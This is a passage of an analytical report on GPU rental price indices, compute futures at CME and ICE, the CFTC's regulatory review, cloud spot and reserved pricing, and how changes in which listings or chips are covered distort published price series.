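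The guide concludes that Ornn probably measures a narrower part of the market, which is plausible. It also concludes that Silicon Data's steadier line is closer to the true price, but steadiness is not evidence of accuracy. According to the guide, Silicon Data's index aggregates rental listings and filters out "transient distortions". If neoclouds briefly ran short of H100s and some customers paid $3.20 for a few days, the index could miss the increase because many sellers hadn't updated their listed prices, and the filter could remove the prices of those that had.

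That week has at least two possible explanations. A few unusual rentals may have distorted Ornn's index while the market stayed calm, or the market may have tightened for a few days and Silicon Data's method smoothed out the change. Knowing how many separate customers paid around $3.20 would help a lot in deciding between them, since two customers would suggest the first explanation and two hundred the second.

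### How many trades are there?

That number is not public, and neither are most others like it. The table shows what is known about the trading behind each measure.

| Measure | Trades | Sellers | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Silicon Data | Undisclosed | "Numerous neoclouds" and an affiliated marketplace | Undisclosed |
| SemiAnalysis one-year contract | Undisclosed | Survey of over 100 neoclouds, buyers and sellers | Undisclosed |
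| CF Benchmarks (draft) | None, posted prices only | 15 named, at least 5 needed | None |
| Advertised median, October 2026 | None, posted prices only | 34 | None |

The measures with the clearest counts of sellers contain no trades. CF Benchmarks names all 15 of its providers, but a provider that rented out nothing for a month would still count. By contrast, BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market* (2026) calls the Ornn index "transaction-based" and reports that it joined the Bloomberg Terminal, a data service for financial firms, in April 2026. The listing makes the index easier to quote, but it doesn't show how many rentals determine the price on a given day.

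The large numbers that index firms publish mostly count something other than completed rentals. Hou refers to "tens of thousands of data points". Silicon Data's total of 3.5 million may include more than rents. Neudata's *Silicon Data*, a profile on a site for buyers of financial data, gives the same figure for a business that also covers memory prices and the cost of using AI models. H100 rents may be only a small part of that total, and completed rentals an even smaller part.

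The CFTC does not seem to have the figures either. Its August 2026 request for comment asked for the volume and the number of separate counterparties in each kind of rental, and whether anyone publishes the prices. Like SemiAnalysis, the CFTC believes that most of the value is in private agreements, though its view is preliminary. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute Just Like Oil* (2025) similarly described the market as "almost entirely bespoke", with each seller quoting a price after the customer explains what it needs.

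### What one large rental can do

Trade counts matter because one customer can move a volume-weighted price when few others are trading. Suppose 500 customers each rent eight H100s for ten hours, at an average of $2.80. That is 40,000 GPU-hours. On the same day, one company rents 256 H100s for a week at $2.30, which adds 43,008 GPU-hours. The index is then:

(40,000 × $2.80 + 43,008 × $2.30) ÷ 83,008 = $2.54

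The index has fallen by 9%, although 500 of the 501 customers paid what they would have paid anyway. If trading returns to normal the next day, the index rises by 10%, back to $2.80. A filter for extreme prices probably wouldn't help, because $2.30 is only 18% below the usual price.

The result also depends on the size of the market and on when the publisher counts the hours:

| Other trading that day | How the publisher counts the large rental | Index |
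|---|---|---|
| 40,000 GPU-hours | No large rental | $2.80 |
| 40,000 GPU-hours | All on the first day | $2.54 |
| 40,000 GPU-hours | Day by day, as the customer uses it | $2.73 for a week |
| 400,000 GPU-hours | All on the first day | $2.75 |

With ten times as much other trading, the same rental lowers the index by less than 2%. A few large, expensive rentals could also push a thinly traded index up, which could explain a spike like Ornn's in May. Without trade counts, though, that explanation is no better supported than a genuine shortage.

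At $2.80 each, 40,000 GPU-hours a day is about $41 million a year. The CFTC cites an estimate by Federico Bandi that all the AI computing hardware in place at the end of 2025 provides services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year. Companies use much of this hardware themselves and never rent it out, so the comparison is loose, but an index of this size would cover around a hundredth of one per cent of even the lower estimate. Real indices may cover much more than my invented one, and the firms could show this most easily by publishing their volumes.

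### Could someone move the price on purpose?

An index based on few trades can mislead a forecaster by accident, and once futures contracts pay out according to that index, people who hold the contracts also have a reason to move it deliberately.

Suppose a cloud company holds futures that gain value when the index falls, and it makes the large rental described above. It rents out 256 GPUs for a week at 50 cents per GPU-hour below the market price, giving up $21,504. The index drops by 26 cents on the day the futures settle, which is worth $189 on each of CME Group's planned 730-hour contracts, so the company profits if it holds 114 or more. The scheme costs less if the customer is a friendly company that returns the discount in some other way.

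Better contract design would make this harder. If the futures settled on the average of 21 daily index values, the company would gain only about $9 per contract from the same rental and would need roughly 2,400 contracts to break even. An exchange can also limit how many contracts one trader may hold. Even without averaging, the company would need about 607 contracts to break even, rather than 114, if the index had ten times as much trading behind it.

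An index of posted prices can be even cheaper to manipulate, because a seller can change a price without renting anything out. Suppose a provider with a quarter of the weight in the CF Benchmarks index starts at the average price, then raises its price by 32%, just below the level at which CF Benchmarks would exclude it. The index rises by 8%. The provider would normally lose customers, but if it has already sold out and keeps its price list online, the increase costs it nothing.

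Kutler (2026), in *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?*, reports the case against the indices made by Ty Greenberg, a co-founder of the compliance company Caffrey.AI. Greenberg points out that a few large providers dominate the market and nobody has to report compute deals, so there is no public dataset from which to build an index. In many commodity markets, the possibility of physical delivery also makes futures prices harder to distort. If someone pushes the price of wheat futures too high, farmers can sell the futures and deliver wheat. A contract that settles in cash against an index lacks this check.

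Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, disagrees and calls Silicon Data's indices "robust, well-constructed and not readily susceptible to manipulation". They draw on numerous neoclouds and a marketplace called Compute Exchange, and don't depend on the prices of a few hyperscalers.

I think Wilson has a good answer to the worry about dominant sellers. If 30 neoclouds had equal weight, one of them would have to raise its price by 30% to move the index by 1%. However, Wilson does not say how many neoclouds there are or how much weight the largest has, and the index excludes hyperscalers, which are the largest sellers in the market. Wilson's answer also doesn't address the lack of mandatory reporting, so an outsider still has to take the firm's word for what goes into the index.

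### Who owns the index firms?

Wilson is not a neutral judge of Silicon Data. DRW has invested in the company, and Wilson co-founded Compute Exchange, which supplies some of its data. Carmen Li is chief executive of both Silicon Data and Compute Exchange.

CME, the exchange that plans to list the futures, has also invested in Silicon Data. It took part in the $30.5 million funding round that the company announced on 11 August 2026, the same day that CME announced the futures' launch date, according to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*. The trading firms DRW, Jump, Wintermute and Tectonic also took part, and some of them are likely to trade the futures. Li has said that Silicon Data aims to be "the independent referee" for compute, but also that its investors are largely its clients.

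Ornn has fewer known ties of this kind. ICE, which plans to use Ornn's index, is not among the backers Kutler lists. Ornn's main potential conflict is still its own trading platform, but a sister company of Silicon Data also runs a trading platform.

As The Next Web points out, firms that need a commodity price often pay someone to publish it. These firms also have the data. CME has a strong reason to want an honest index, since few people would trade a contract they expected insiders to rig. But Libor, an interest-rate benchmark used in contracts worldwide, shows what can go wrong when contributors to a benchmark also profit from its movements, and Europe now has dedicated rules for benchmarks as a result. There is no public evidence that anyone has manipulated a GPU index, but the ownership ties are a reason to ask for more disclosure than Silicon Data and Ornn have provided so far.

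CF Benchmarks promises some of the usual safeguards in its draft. An oversight body would review the method at least once a year, and the firm would consult users before any material change.

### The futures contracts

A futures contract lets two parties fix a price now for a trade at a later date. A data-centre operator can sell futures to protect itself against falling rents, and an AI company can buy them to protect itself against rising ones. CME and Silicon Data first announced their plan for such contracts on 12 May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *CME to Create Futures Market for Computing Power Backing AI* (2026).

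CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes one contract based on Silicon Data's H100 index and another based on its B200 index. Both settle in cash, and traders could buy or sell them for any of the next 36 months. A one-cent change in the index is worth $7.30 per contract, so at a price of $2.74, a contract would cover about $2,000 of computing. CME planned to start trading on 5 October 2026.

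ICE plans to offer futures on Ornn's index. A second plan, announced in July, uses an index from the compute exchange NATIVX. Chmiel (2026) explains in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* that this index measures computing and network capacity after adjusting for energy use. It is therefore not a GPU-hour price, and there is no particular reason to expect it to move with the H100 indices. A newer venue, Architect, wants to link its contracts to physical capacity, which could provide some of the discipline that cash settlement lacks.

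The disagreements between indices would be a problem for anyone using these contracts. Suppose a company rents 100 H100s at $3.53 an hour and buys 100 contracts on an index at $2.74. Its provider then raises the rate to $4.00, but the index doesn't move. The company pays an extra $34,310 a month and receives nothing from its futures. Traders call this basis risk, and Chmiel notes that it would be even greater for a company renting H200s, since neither of CME's contracts covers that chip.

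Some people in the industry doubt that compute is suitable for futures. Kelly Littlepage, founder of the trading company OneChronos, told Axios that compute "fails every measure of being a commodity". Nobody can store an unused GPU-hour and sell it next month, and one H100 is not always interchangeable with another. Littlepage also has a commercial interest, because OneChronos is seeking approval for a marketplace where buyers and sellers can specify such differences.

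### The regulator's review

US law allows an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", the phrase Wilson used. Under the CFTC's guidance, a cash-settled contract needs a reference price that is reliable, widely accepted, public and timely. The price also has to come from a market that has enough trading and isn't easy to manipulate. An exchange can certify for itself that a contract meets the standard, or ask the CFTC for approval.

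In its request for comment, published on 21 August 2026, the CFTC took the preliminary view that compute might not yet be standardised, interchangeable or liquid enough to resemble the commodities that usually underlie futures. It asked whether it should allow a contract to settle against a price based on data the CFTC cannot observe or verify. It also asked whether futures trading might change how providers set posted rates and allocate capacity. If it did, an index could become a worse measure of the market once people traded futures based on it.

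Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reported that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the long review when the prediction-market company Kalshi already offered a similar product. Wilson also called it a mistake to delay the launch for a lengthy comment period.

CME missed the October date. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) reported that the CFTC had extended its review of the two contracts to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" and the consultation that was still open.

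The comment period ended on 20 October with more than 100 responses, according to Srinivasan (2026), in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*. Two of the letters came from organisations with an interest in approval:

- Ornn wants the CFTC to apply existing law to compute rather than write new rules. Lai (2026), in *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*, reports that Ornn would keep the established protections against manipulation and distorted settlement prices.
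- The Hyperliquid Policy Center wants the CFTC to allow contracts on both GPU rents and the price of using AI models, including perpetual contracts, which have no expiry date. It would let several indices serve as settlement prices if each met a standard of reliability. In return, it suggests that exchanges should monitor trading, limit positions and borrowing, and disclose how the index works.

The proposal for several indices is sensible given how much the existing ones disagree, because a trader could choose the one closest to its own costs. But it would also split a small market among several contracts, leaving less trading in each.

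The CME and ICE futures appear not to have begun trading by the start of December 2026, even though the extended review had ended. In mid-November, CME's product page still gave the launch date as "later this year", pending regulatory review. Srinivasan (2026), in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*, reported on 18 November that two other exchanges, Architect and Nodal, were also still seeking approval.

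## Do spot prices and discounts respond to demand?

The three largest clouds set the prices of interruptible GPU capacity themselves and don't let customers bid for it. At least one seems to set some of these prices as a fixed share of its on-demand price. Demand can affect such a price only when the company decides to change it, even though you might expect interruptible prices to follow demand most closely, since the machines would otherwise sit idle.

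### From bidding to posted prices

AWS began selling interruptible machines in 2009 and originally took bids for them. Each customer named the most it would pay per hour and got a machine if its bid was above the current price, according to AWS's January 2017 documentation, *How Spot Instances Work*. Chelupati and Pary explain in *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model* that AWS set the price at the highest bid it had not fulfilled.

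Suppose AWS had three spare machines and five customers bid $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1. The top three would each pay $2. If a sixth customer then bid $3.50, the price would rise by half, to $3, and the customer who had bid $3 would lose its machine.

AWS ended bidding in November 2017. Since then, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model* (2017), prices "adjust gradually based on long-term trends in supply and demand". Chelupati and Pary say prices adjust over days and weeks. The rule is still in force, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances Pricing* states that AWS sets the prices. Customers can still name a maximum price, but setting a high one no longer displaces another customer. In the example, the sixth customer would probably find no machine available, and the price would initially stay at $2.

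Google can now change its spot prices up to once a day, according to Google Cloud's *Spot VMs pricing*. In 2022 the limit was once a month, which Killips (2022) presented in *New Google Cloud Spot VM price reductions* as an advantage for customers who wanted predictable bills. Microsoft's *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines* gives no schedule for price changes. Azure spot prices vary by region and machine type, and customers never pay more than the standard rate.

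Vast.ai still uses bidding. According to its *Rental Type Overview*, the machine's owner sets a fixed on-demand price, while customers bid for interruptible use and can lose the machine to a higher bid. These bids respond to demand immediately, but each is for a particular machine, so a high price may only mean that two customers wanted the same one. The data-centre company Equinix also ran a bidding market for spare servers, but the market's closing date was 20 June 2025, according to Equinix's *The Spot Market*.

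| Seller | Who sets the interruptible price | Advertised discount | How often it may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | AWS | Up to 90% | Gradually, no stated limit |
| Google Cloud | Google | Up to 91% | At most once a day |
| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft | Up to 90% | No stated limit |
| Vast.ai | Bidders | 50–80% | Whenever someone bids |

Advertised discounts are a poor guide to what a GPU costs, because "up to 90%" also covers a discount of 5%. Google used to advertise a minimum discount too. TechRadar's *Google Cloud is cutting the price of some virtual machines*, on the 2022 price cuts, reported a range of 60% to 91%. Some of Google's GPU discounts are now well below 60%.

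All three cloud providers say that supply and demand influence their prices, which is probably true, but how often the prices can change limits what the data can show. A Google price can change at most once a day, so if software records it every five minutes, at most one of the 288 daily observations can contain a new price.

### The hidden minimum in Amazon's early prices

Even when AWS took bids, its spot prices may rarely have reflected them. *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues, 2013) studied 64 price histories from November 2009 to July 2010, covering eight types of ordinary, non-GPU server in four regions with two operating systems.

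For every possible bid, the researchers calculated how much of the time the published price was at or below it, which is how often a customer making that bid could have had a machine. This availability rose in a straight line with the bid within a narrow band of prices, then levelled off abruptly, usually above 95%.

The same shape appeared for every type of machine. When the researchers divided each price by the on-demand price, the bands matched across all the Linux machines in Virginia, and across all those in the other three regions. Thousands of customers bidding independently would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. Bidding inside the band also made little sense, since a slightly higher bid bought almost uninterrupted use.

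The researchers concluded that AWS usually set the price with a hidden reserve price, a minimum below which it ignored bids. AWS seemed to move this minimum at random between a floor F and a ceiling C, both of them fractions of the on-demand price. A simple formula fitted most of the price changes the team tested:

Δᵢ = −0.7 × Δᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the latest price change, Δᵢ₋₁ is the one before it, and εᵢ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.39 × (C − F). The formula does not depend on what customers bid. For a machine that costs $1 on demand, the band might run from 40 to 45 cents. After a 2-cent rise, the price would next fall by 1.4 cents on average, plus or minus about 2 cents of noise. The algorithm redraws the noise whenever the price would leave the band.

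The researchers also found no weekly cycle in AWS's Singapore prices, although customers of three IBM clouds used much more capacity on some days of the week than on others. They then simulated auctions using records of real computing jobs. When the minimum price moved randomly, availability rose in a straight line as the bid increased and then levelled off, as in the AWS data. It rose unevenly when the minimum price was fixed.

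On average, prices were above the band only 2% of the time. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues infer that the rest of the time, prices rarely reflected real bids.

I think the researchers are probably right, although their evidence is indirect. AWS didn't disclose its algorithm, and the 98% figure assumes that the algorithm produced all the prices inside the band. But in the histories the team checked, the average price was slightly below the middle of the band, whereas real bids would have pushed it above the middle. The band then vanished from the data in October 2011, which is much easier to explain by a change at AWS than by a sudden change in demand.

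The prices still gave some information about demand. Prices inside the band suggested that AWS had spare machines, and a jump above it suggested that customers were competing for them. Small movements within the band gave no information about demand, but at least two earlier research teams had treated them as evidence of what customers were willing to pay.

### Flexible-start and reserved capacity

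Google also discounts GPUs for customers who are flexible about when they start. With "flex-start", a customer requests machines and waits until Google has some free. With "calendar mode", the customer reserves them for particular dates and pays for the whole reservation. The table compares both with Google's interruptible prices, using price lists from August and September 2026. The flex-start and calendar prices come from Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing*.

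| Chip | Interruptible, per GPU-hour | Flex-start | Calendar mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | $2.93 | $2.40 | – |
| H100 | $6.64 | $4.79 | $5.20 |
| H200 | $6.13 | $5.30 | $7.42 |
| B200 | $4.95 | $8.06 | $11.28 |

Some of these prices are hard to explain by supply and demand. An interruptible H100 costs 28% more than one reserved in advance, even though Google can take the interruptible one back at any time. An interruptible B200 costs $4.95, compared with $6.64 for an interruptible H100, even though the B200 is newer and faster and has more than twice the memory. Few customers would pay for the H100 if they could get a B200 at that price. Most likely B200s are seldom available at $4.95, or Google sets the prices of different products separately and hasn't made them consistent.

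The calendar price is exactly 1.4 times the flex-start price for the H200, the B200 and three generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Five separate markets would be very unlikely to produce the same ratio. The H100 is an exception, with a ratio of about 1.09.

Flex-start prices also change rarely. Google Cloud charged $4.79 for an H100 in both May and September 2026, and none of the other GPU prices on the list changed either. In May, it described the prices as "updated infrequently" and intended most of them to be the same in every region. Over those months, H100 rental prices elsewhere moved a good deal, including the 18% fall in Ornn's index in late May.

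AWS's closest equivalent is Capacity Blocks, the advance reservations whose prices appeared at the start. AWS updates these prices on a schedule and says the changes follow trends in supply and demand. Customers pay the rate in force on the day they book, even if the machines are for a later date, so a rate change affects only new bookings.

### The algebra of a fixed discount

Suppose a provider sells interruptible machines at a fixed discount to its on-demand price. Let L be the on-demand list price, S the interruptible price and d the discount:

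S = (1 − d) × L

If the list price is $4 and the discount is 50%, the spot price is $2. If the provider raises the list price by 10% to $4.40 and keeps the same discount, the spot price also rises by 10%, to $2.20. The spot price can change only if the provider resets the list price or the discount, however many customers are trying to rent the machines.

Averaging the two prices adds no information, because the average, (1 − d/2) × L, changes by the same percentage as L. In an index with other sellers, including both prices counts one decision twice. Suppose three other sellers charge $3 on demand and don't sell interruptible capacity. If the index uses only on-demand prices, the first provider's 10% increase raises the average from $3.25 to $3.35, or 3.1%. If the index also includes the interruptible price, the average rises from $3.00 to $3.12, or 4.0%.

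A change in the discount can look like a large movement in the market. If the provider cuts d from 50% to 40%, S rises 20%, from $2 to $2.40, while the on-demand price stays at $4. It is therefore better to compare S/L, the share of the on-demand price that the customer pays, than discounts. A customer with a 69% discount pays 35% more than one with a 77% discount, even though the two discounts sound similar.

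### Telling a fixed discount from a market price

Providers don't usually announce that a discount is fixed, but several patterns suggest it:

- S/L stays constant over time, or is the same for several chips.
- The price stays flat for a long time and then jumps, especially by a round percentage.
- The price changes by the same percentage in many regions at once.

These tests mainly help establish how many separate decisions produced a set of prices. They can't show why a provider changed a price, and the signs are not proof. A price can be flat because the market is quiet, and a surge in demand can raise prices everywhere, though it is unlikely to raise them all by exactly the same percentage.

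Google's interruptible price for the H100 closely fits a fixed 40% discount from the on-demand price. Holori's *a3-highgpu-8g*, a page from a cloud-cost calculator, lists the on-demand price of an eight-H100 machine in January 2026 as $88.49 an hour. The interruptible price in August was $53.09, or 60.0% of the on-demand price. The ratio is also about 60% for the L4, a smaller Nvidia chip, using the on-demand price in gpu-cost.pages.dev's *Google Cloud GPU rental pricing*. Using the same source, the ratio is 58% for both versions of the A100 and 56% for the H200.

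That third-party list also has interruptible prices from June 2026, when the A100 and H200 cost about 50% of their on-demand prices. By August, their interruptible prices had risen 14% to 16%. If the figures are right, Google probably reduced its discount on all of these chips at about the same time. It may have done so because demand was strong, but that would be one piece of evidence rather than three. The two lists may also cover different regions, which could explain some or all of the apparent rise.

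Research papers on interruptible GPUs report larger discounts. *SPOTLIGHT* (Lai, An and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 69% to 77% from a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, and gives its own figure of 71.5%, based on the price pages of AWS, Google and Microsoft. At a 71.5% discount, the customer pays 28.5% of the regular price, less than half the 60% that Google charged for an H100 in August. The difference might come from the date, the region or the choice of regular price. A single discount taken from a paper is a poor guide to what a particular provider charges.

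AWS's spot prices for H100s probably reflect how many spare machines each location has. Within one region in mid-2026, they ranged from 30% to 99% of the on-demand price, and a single company-wide discount would not produce such a wide range.

However, even a spot price that responds to demand may stop rising when demand is strongest. Few customers would pay more than AWS's on-demand rate of $6.88 for an interruptible H100 while they could rent an uninterrupted one at that rate, and Azure never charges more than its standard rate for spot machines. Once the spot price reaches the on-demand rate, further demand makes machines harder to get but doesn't raise the price.

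### List prices are decisions too

Providers also set on-demand prices at their discretion, and AWS has twice made large changes to its prices in a single step.

AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) announced that on-demand prices would fall from 1 June 2025 by up to 45% for H100 machines, up to 26% for one kind of H200 machine and up to 33% for A100 machines. A summary on the news site daily.dev puts the H100 cut at 44–45%. If it was 44%, and the mid-2026 price of $6.88 has applied since then, AWS previously charged about $12.29.

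A cut this large can sharply lower a small index even if no other seller changes its price. The five sellers in the earlier examples had an average price of $2.80. If AWS is added with equal weight, its cut from $12.29 to $6.88 lowers the six-seller average from $4.38 to $3.48, or 21%.

AWS (2025) presented the June price cut as a way to pass on savings from its growing scale. Contract prices for H100s had also been falling since early 2024, so AWS was probably catching up, at least in part, with that earlier decline. The cut is therefore not good evidence of a sudden fall in demand.

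The same decision also changed several price lists. AWS cut the price of its Savings Plans, which are discounted commitments, within days of the on-demand cut, and applied both reductions in every region where it offered the machines. A week later, it extended cuts of up to 45% to SageMaker, its service for building AI models (*Announcing price reductions for Amazon SageMaker AI GPU-accelerated instances*, 2025). A database tracking these prices would record dozens of reductions, but they would not be independent evidence of a weaker market.

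AWS moved in the other direction in January 2026, when it raised some Capacity Block prices by about 15%. Techzine's *AWS increases EC2 Capacity Block prices by 15 percent* notes that it did so over a weekend and without a separate announcement. According to Techstrong IT, hourly prices for machines with eight H200s changed as follows:

| Machine and location | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
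| P5e, most regions | $34.61 | $39.80 | 15.0% |
| P5en, most regions | $36.18 | $41.61 | 15.0% |
| P5e, US West | $43.26 | $49.75 | 15.0% |

The P5e already cost 25% more in US West than in most other regions, which suggests that local conditions were different there. Yet its price rose by the same percentage there as elsewhere. In a LinkedIn post quoted by InfoQ (2026), the cloud economist Corey Quinn called the change "a policy decision, not supply/demand". InfoQ also reports that the increase covered more machines than the two in the table, including those with H100s and A100s.

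AWS confirmed the increase but disagreed about the reason. A spokesperson told ITPro that the new prices reflected "the supply/demand patterns we expect this quarter" (*AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*).

Quinn and AWS could both be right. AWS may have forecast a shortage and applied the same increase everywhere. In that case, the new price reflects AWS's forecast of demand for the whole quarter, not what customers were doing in each region. If the forecast turned out to be wrong, customers would still pay the higher price until the next scheduled review in April.

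Later changes followed the same pattern. Spheron (2026), a competing GPU cloud, recorded AWS's Capacity Block prices on 15 July. Since January, the P5e price had risen another 20%. The P5en price had also risen 20% in Europe and Asia, and its main rate had risen another 10%. These round percentages suggest that AWS was adjusting a price list, even if strong demand was the reason.

### When there is a price but no machine

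A posted price shows what a machine would cost, but not whether one is available. Jeong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ShuntServe*, monitored interruptible capacity in AWS's us-west-2 region, in Oregon, from 13 to 18 March 2026 to see when a customer could get enough GPUs to run Llama-3-405B, a very large open model from Meta. Suitable H100 capacity was available 28.64% of the time, or about 41 of the 144 hours. They could not get a B200 at any point.

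The test covered one region of one cloud for six days, and a customer who needed just one H100 might have done better. The results also don't apply to on-demand or reserved machines. The team could not get B200s at any point in the test, so it could not have bought them at any interruptible price AWS posted. Machines with smaller GPUs, such as the L4, were often available when those with H100s were not, so the shortage varied by chip.

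Low availability can wipe out most of a discount. Suppose a company needs an H100 around the clock. It rents an interruptible one at $2.07 an hour whenever it can and pays the on-demand price of $6.88 the rest of the time. If a is the share of the time that interruptible machines are available, the average cost is:

a × $2.07 + (1 − a) × $6.88

| Interruptible machines available | Average cost per hour | Saving compared with on-demand |
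|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | $2.07 | 70% |
| 90% | $2.55 | 63% |
| 28.64% | $5.50 | 20% |
| Never | $6.88 | None |

If availability fell from 90% to 28.64% and neither posted price changed, the company's costs would more than double, but an index of interruptible prices would stay flat. The company could be even worse off if on-demand machines had also sold out, as on-demand H100s did in early 2026.

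Some providers publish figures that partly fill this gap. Azure gives customers 90 days of price history for interruptible machines and an eviction rate, the chance that it will take a machine back within the next hour. At an hourly rate of 10%, a machine has an 8% chance of lasting a full day. But the eviction rate covers only customers who already have a machine. In a region with no spare GPUs, the few customers who have one might keep it for weeks while everyone else gets none. Measuring this shortage requires repeated attempts to rent machines, as in the test by Jeong and colleagues.

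## What happens to the series when listings change or new chips arrive?

In the earlier example of a marketplace and four neoclouds, the index rose by 5% when cheap machines sold out, although nobody had changed a price. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in what it covers. Composition effects can also occur when a seller takes its price offline, new chips arrive, or listings move from one category to another.

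### When the cheapest seller leaves

Pulse, a small publisher of GPU prices, takes the median on-demand price of an H100 at five neoclouds: Lambda, Runpod, CoreWeave, Paperspace and Verda. Suppose the five prices are $2.20, $2.60, $3.00, $3.60 and $4.40, with a median of $3.00. If the cheapest seller sells out and removes its listing, Pulse would publish the average of the two middle prices that remain, $3.00 and $3.60. That is $3.30, a rise of 10%. If the next cheapest seller also removed its listing, Pulse would publish $3.60. Pulse adds a warning about thin data only when fewer than three sellers are left.

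The size of the jump depends on the gap between the middle prices, so the median would still have gone from $3.00 to $3.30 if the departing seller had charged $1.00 instead of $2.20. New sellers can lower the median, as a sixth neocloud charging $2.00 would have done by bringing the original $3.00 down to $2.80.

In a shortage, cheap sellers will probably sell out first, so the composition effect pushes the index up just when other sellers may be raising their prices.

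Some trackers keep listings for machines that are out of stock, which avoids the jump but leaves in prices that nobody can currently pay. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) presents posted prices compiled for the technology research site AIMultiple. In the site's catalogue for 5 November 2026, only 30% of H100 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings were confirmed as available. Many of the rest had an unknown status and may not have been sold out.

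The mix of listings also affects discounts calculated across many sellers. In Sarı's figures for early November, the median reserved price was 46% below the median on-demand price for the B300 and 17% below it for the H100. The two medians come from different sets of providers, and the reserved one mixes commitments of different lengths, so these figures don't show that sellers discounted the B300 much more heavily than the H100.

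### When a listing changes category

A listing can stay online at the same price and still leave one series for another. There are at least four ways this can happen, and publishers have different rules for each:

| What changes | How publishers treat it |
|---|---|
| Chip variant (SXM, PCIe or NVL) | AIMultiple combines them; Pulse and CF Benchmarks count only SXM |
| On-demand or interruptible | Pulse, CF Benchmarks and AIMultiple keep them apart |
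| One GPU or a machine with eight | Pulse uses the smallest standard machine; CF Benchmarks counts every size, per GPU |
| Verified or unverified host | CF Benchmarks counts only verified machines on marketplaces |

The PCIe version of the H100 is a card for an ordinary server slot, unlike the SXM, and the NVL is a card designed for linking to others. Some sellers write only "H100", so the publisher has to decide which version they mean.

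Moving one listing between categories can lower the average price of both. Suppose a tracker has three PCIe listings at $1.80, $2.00 and $2.60, and two SXM listings at $2.80 and $3.20. The averages are $2.13 and $3.00. The tracker's maintainers then find that the $2.60 machine is an SXM and move it. The PCIe average falls to $1.90 and the SXM average to $2.87, although the average of all five listings is still $2.48.

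Machine size can cause a similar problem. For Verda, Pulse uses the smallest machine available. If Verda's single-GPU machines sold out and a larger machine cost 5% less per GPU, Verda's entry in the index could fall by 5% because of a shortage.

Pulse reviews any price more than 50% away from the median and promises to log exclusions, including those for misclassified products, on a public corrections page. But the 50% threshold would miss many of the most likely errors. For example, a $2.00 PCIe card wrongly included in an SXM series with a median of $3.00 is only 33% below the median.

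GPU price publishers seem to document few such errors in public. The closest well-documented case concerns the number of chips rather than their price. In April 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI recorded in its *Changelog* a correction to its estimates of who owns the world's AI chips. It had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other", which inflated the world total by the equivalent of around 1 million H100s, or about 5%. The entry gives the cause and size of the error, so anyone who used the old figure can work out how much the error affected their work.

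### A price rise made mostly of new chips

AIMultiple divides GPUs into three groups by age. From October 2024 to November 2026, the median on-demand price of the newest group ("last released") rose 157%, from $2.12 to $5.45. The middle group, which includes the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. A reader might conclude that the newest chips had become much scarcer.

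The newest group consists of Nvidia's B200, B300 and RTX 5090 gaming card, and AMD's MI300X. The B200 was not yet generally available to rent in October 2024, and the B300 came later still. Nvidia released the RTX 5090 in January 2025. The $2.12 was therefore most likely the price of the MI300X alone.

Sarı takes a median for each chip and then the median of those medians. The table shows what happens as the chips arrive one at a time, using November 2026 prices throughout:

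| Chips for rent | Group median |
|---|---|
| MI300X ($2.92) | $2.92 |
| Add the RTX 5090 ($0.72) | $1.82 |
| Add the B200 ($7.99) | $2.92 |
| Add the B300 ($9.32) | $5.45 |

Adding the B300 raises the median by 87% even if no chip's price changes. If the $2.12 price was for the MI300X, that chip's own price rose by 38% over the two years, about a quarter of the increase shown on the chart.

The $5.45 figure is also odd to quote, because it is the midpoint between the MI300X and B200 prices, and no chip in the group costs close to that. The B300's price could double without changing it. The MI300X price is one of the two used in the calculation, but none of the MI300X listings in the November catalogue were confirmed as available, and 84% had unknown availability.

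The middle group has a similar weakness. Its median is far below the $3.92 price of an H100, so the H100 could double in price without changing the median. Sarı warns that the available models and providers can change, and publishes a separate price for each chip, which is much more useful than the group medians.

### The old chip that jumped 48%

GetDeploying's median price for the V100 rose 48% in one week of November 2026. Nvidia released the chip in 2017, and it has little appeal for most AI work today. Thunder Compute, which rents out the more modern RTX A6000 for $0.35 an hour, describes that card as far faster. The company has an interest in making the V100 look bad, but few people would dispute the comparison. A sudden rush of customers for V100s is therefore possible but not very likely.

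List prices at the better-known sellers don't explain the jump either. Thunder Compute's guide listed the V100 at $3.06 on AWS, $2.95 on Oracle, $2.30 on Paperspace and $0.79 on Lambda in late October, and all four prices were unchanged in late November. The cheapest offer in the guide was $0.13.

With prices this far apart, losing one seller could shift the median sharply. Suppose an index included only the $0.13 offer, Lambda, Paperspace and Oracle. The median would be halfway between $0.79 and $2.30, or about $1.55. If the $0.13 offer disappeared, the median would rise 49% to $2.30.

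My best guess is that a change in the set of sellers caused the jump. But GetDeploying covers other sellers too, so the cause may have been something else, such as one provider in the middle of the range raising its price. Comparing the lists of sellers and prices from before and after the jump would show the cause.

### Comparing only what was there before

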